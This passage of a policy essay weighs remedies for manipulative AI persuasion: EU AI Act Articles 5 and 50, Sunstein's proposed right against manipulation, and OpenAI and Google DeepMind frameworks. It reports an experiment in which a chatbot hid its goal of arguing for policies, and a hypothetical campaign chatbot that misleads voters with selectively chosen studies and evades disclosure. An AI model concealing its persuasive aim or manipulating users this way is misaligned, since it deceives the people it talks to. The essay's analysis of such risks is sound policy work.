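The standard reply is that dishonest people ignore rules, so a fraudster won't label his chatbot honestly. People can also download an open model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and retrain it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing or altering a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards.

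This reply works well for fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few victims. It is less convincing for mass persuasion, where the hard part is getting people to listen. The companies behind popular chatbots already have an audience, and they have offices, reputations and money to lose. A rule that bound only those companies would still cover many of the conversations in which people ask an AI for advice.

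### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has one article on manipulation and another on disclosure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

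The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a language model can have intentions. The ban could also cover a company that trained a chatbot to win agreement and never checked how the chatbot did so.

However, the harm threshold excludes a lot. The law firm Arthur Cox lists systems that official guidelines consider unlikely to cause significant harm, including one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. This approach is based mainly on the results of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also count harm in the process of manipulation, and they say that harms too small to matter much to any one person might add up to a large harm to society.

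The housing chatbot would probably escape the ban. Hiding its purpose might count as a deceptive technique, but a regulator would also have to show that supporting denser housing was likely to cause significant harm. To do that, the regulator would almost have to settle the political question the voter was discussing. But without the harm requirement, a company might face an enormous fine over a mildly pushy sales chatbot, and cautious companies might stop their chatbots from arguing for anything.

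Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, has no harm threshold but requires much less. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) explains that providers, who supply AI systems, must design them to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. Deployers, who use the systems, have other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes and disclosing AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed the text.

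The law firm CMS suggests that a customer-service chatbot could comply with a notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system". The maximum fine for failing to comply is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the maximum under Article 5. Providers don't need a notice when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with an AI, though another firm, William Fry, reports that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines. The Commission approved the content of its final guidelines in July 2026. They apply only once it has formally adopted them in every official language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

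The Commission expects these duties to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. That seems optimistic for conversations with chatbots, since the EU's label made no measurable difference in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They caution that their result doesn't cover social media feeds, where readers may not know that a machine wrote a post. With a label, the Reddit users who argued with secret AI accounts would have known they were arguing with AI, but they might not have been harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

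Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the voter what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr find a better model in Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and the reasoning behind the choice. The regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add its emphasis on purpose to the AI Act's emphasis on identity.

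In the housing case, a notice of this kind might include the campaign's name and the fact that its chatbot argues for denser housing when talking to opponents and against it when talking to supporters. The voter would probably learn more from the second fact than from the name. But even with this notice, she wouldn't know that she had seen only 8 of 20 studies. Officials would also have to decide which chatbots count as political. A charity's advice service that tends to recommend more building could be hard to classify.

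Requiring disclosure would also hinder some persuaders who have something true and useful to say. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments could use chatbots to inform people and build support during major social challenges. They worry that people who react badly to a disclosure might turn against the cause as well as the campaign. Their experiment may understate how much disclosure hinders persuasion, because participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue. In real life, some people would close the window as soon as they read the notice.

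### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, makes a more general proposal than either article. He argues that it is time to recognise a moral right against manipulation, but warns that a legal right might be too vague or too broad. He would begin by banning the worst practices, such as hidden contract terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

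In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Sunstein compares this right to the right to privacy, which was a fairly new idea around 1900 and which lawyers gradually made specific. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objects that hiding a contract term is simply fraud. Sunstein replies that a seller who includes the term but makes it hard to find may not have committed fraud but has still manipulated the customer. He wants new law to cover conduct that falls between fraud and fair dealing.

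A general legal right not to be manipulated would be hard to draft because people disagree about ordinary cases, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a surgeon who quotes a survival rate rather than a death rate. A broad law might forbid the surgeon to quote either. Chatbots raise the same problem, since Akbulut and colleagues' expert and non-expert labellers agreed no better than chance on borderline messages. If courts had to rely on such judgements, a company couldn't know in advance whether its chatbot was legal.

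Starting with the worst practices avoids this difficulty but leaves out the manipulation that worries Sunstein most. When Cowen asks him which manipulations most endanger America, Sunstein mentions political information that prevents people from having a clear sense of the world. Yet the laws he proposes first are about commerce, and he wants "a lot of room for free tweeting".

American constitutional law would make political manipulation hard to regulate. Sunstein thinks that an AI has no right to free speech, but that the people who make and use it do. In his view, the government couldn't stop people from asking a chatbot about a particular country, or regulate a candidate's speech because an AI wrote most of it. False advertising has no such protection, so the voter would have a better legal claim against a chatbot that sold her a subscription with hidden terms than against one that misled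 her about rents.

Sunstein also suggests letting the victim of a damaging falsehood sue for a tiny sum and a correction, even if the speaker was merely careless. He is talking about libel, but the idea might work well for chatbots, because a company that keeps its chatbot's transcripts could send a correction to exactly the people who heard a false claim. Such corrections worked well in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, where they came within minutes. A court order would take much longer, and it wouldn't help against a chatbot that had said only true things.

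### How developers treat persuasion

Developers can go further than the law, because they can decline to release a model or to serve a customer. OpenAI originally included persuasion among the risks it tracked in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), the company said at the time that it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", so in principle it could have withheld a model for being too persuasive.

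OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework now prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift in public opinion would be unlikely to meet the last condition, even though it could be important.

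OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta and Anthropic have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in published documents about their models. Publishing such rules lets outsiders compare them with what a model does.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot using GPT-5.6 Terra evidently complied with instructions to argue for political policies and hide that goal. This wasn't a real campaign, and OpenAI might have detected and stopped a real one. But the model apparently wouldn't reliably refuse to help a campaign that broke the company's rules.

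Manipulation has since reappeared in a separate OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designed to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but sets none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

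The EU requirements come from a European Commission code of practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, and they did not have in mind a campaign that adapts a small open model.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is in conversation, though the success of an influence operation also depends on how many people it reaches. But a company can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers, and on its own service it may miss a chatbot that misleads people with accurate facts.

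Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must assess the remaining risk and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

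Google also calls its threshold exploratory. Today's models can clearly change beliefs, but it is much harder to test whether this would lead to severe harm. King says Google is exploring ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes conversations, such as ones about deeply held personal beliefs.

The framework also recommends a level of security against theft for such a model. It advises against the most costly measures, partly on the grounds that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. A public trained to resist manipulation would presumably be one of those defences. If developers expect the public to protect itself, they might take fewer precautions, and premise 5 should count this as a possible downside of inoculation. There is no sign that this has happened yet. Google recommends the same level of security for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

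Competition may weaken these policies too. When Google decides whether a release is acceptably safe, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This makes sense for a single release, because holding back one model achieves little if people can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google says some safeguards will benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

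### Comparing the remedies

The table compares truth constraints, intent disclosure and public inoculation, using the experimental results from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it blocks | Does it spare honest persuasion? | Who can evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth constraint | Many false claims, but not paltering | Mostly; debunking worked as well as before | Anyone using a model without the constraint, or misleading people with true facts |
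| Intent disclosure | The mistake of taking an advocate for a neutral source | Unclear; it halved persuasion, and nobody tested whether sound arguments lost less | Operators who conceal or misdescribe their purpose |
| Public inoculation | The claims or techniques in the lesson, until people forget it | Some lessons do, but others also reduce belief in true claims | Persuaders who use claims or techniques the lesson didn't cover |

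The truth constraint interferes least with honest persuasion, because an honest persuader doesn't need false claims. It would do little about the housing chatbot, whose claims are already accurate. Disclosure would reveal that chatbot's purpose, but it might also make people dismiss good advice from a public health agency. Of the three, only inoculation can work against a persuader who breaks every rule, because it doesn't require developers or operators to cooperate.

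AI companies could make disclosure harder to evade. A campaign that rents a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google has to send its instructions to that company's computers. The company could therefore require the model to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it has been told to argue for a side, or could automatically generate a disclosure notice from the instructions. Businesses may object that their instructions contain trade secrets, but the notice could state only the chatbot's aim.

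The campaign could still get around this by misleading the developer as well. It might give the chatbot a file of only the 8 favourable studies and ask it to answer questions from that file. The instructions would look neutral, and the chatbot could honestly say that nobody had told it to take a side. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the file with the research the campaign left out. If the campaign ran an open model on its own computers, the developer wouldn't see the instructions or the file.

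### How rules change the value of inoculation

Rules for persuaders can also change whether inoculation does more good than harm. The lesson in the earlier example cuts misleading persuasion by 50% and sound persuasion by 16%, so it is worthwhile only when more than about 24% of attempts are misleading.

Suppose 40 of every 100 attempts at persuasion are misleading when there are no rules. The next table compares this case with two invented sets of rules. One set stops three-quarters of the misleading attempts and none of the sound ones. The other is so burdensome that half of the honest persuaders give up, while the dishonest ones carry on.

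| Rules | Misleading attempts | Sound attempts | Share that misleads | Is the lesson worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% | Yes |
| Well aimed | 10 | 60 | 14% | No |
| Burdensome | 40 | 30 | 57% | Yes |

Good rules could therefore turn a helpful lesson into a harmful one if it also makes people a little more resistant to sound persuasion. The lesson would stop some of the few remaining misleading attempts from working, but people would lose more by resisting sound ones. The same lesson would be more valuable under bad rules. A lesson that didn't affect how people respond to sound persuasion would help under either set of rules, although under good rules people would have to decide whether the smaller benefit was worth their time.

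But the remaining attempts may be worse than average, because fraudsters are among the persuaders most willing to break rules. If each misleading success does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, the same lesson is worthwhile when more than about 3% of attempts are misleading (0.16 / (10 × 0.50 + 0.16) ≈ 0.03).

So some kinds of inoculation would still be needed even with good rules. Such rules would strengthen the case for lessons about fraud and weaken the case for lessons about persuasive AI in general. People can learn never to send money because of an online conversation without becoming more suspicious of a chatbot's advice about a rash.
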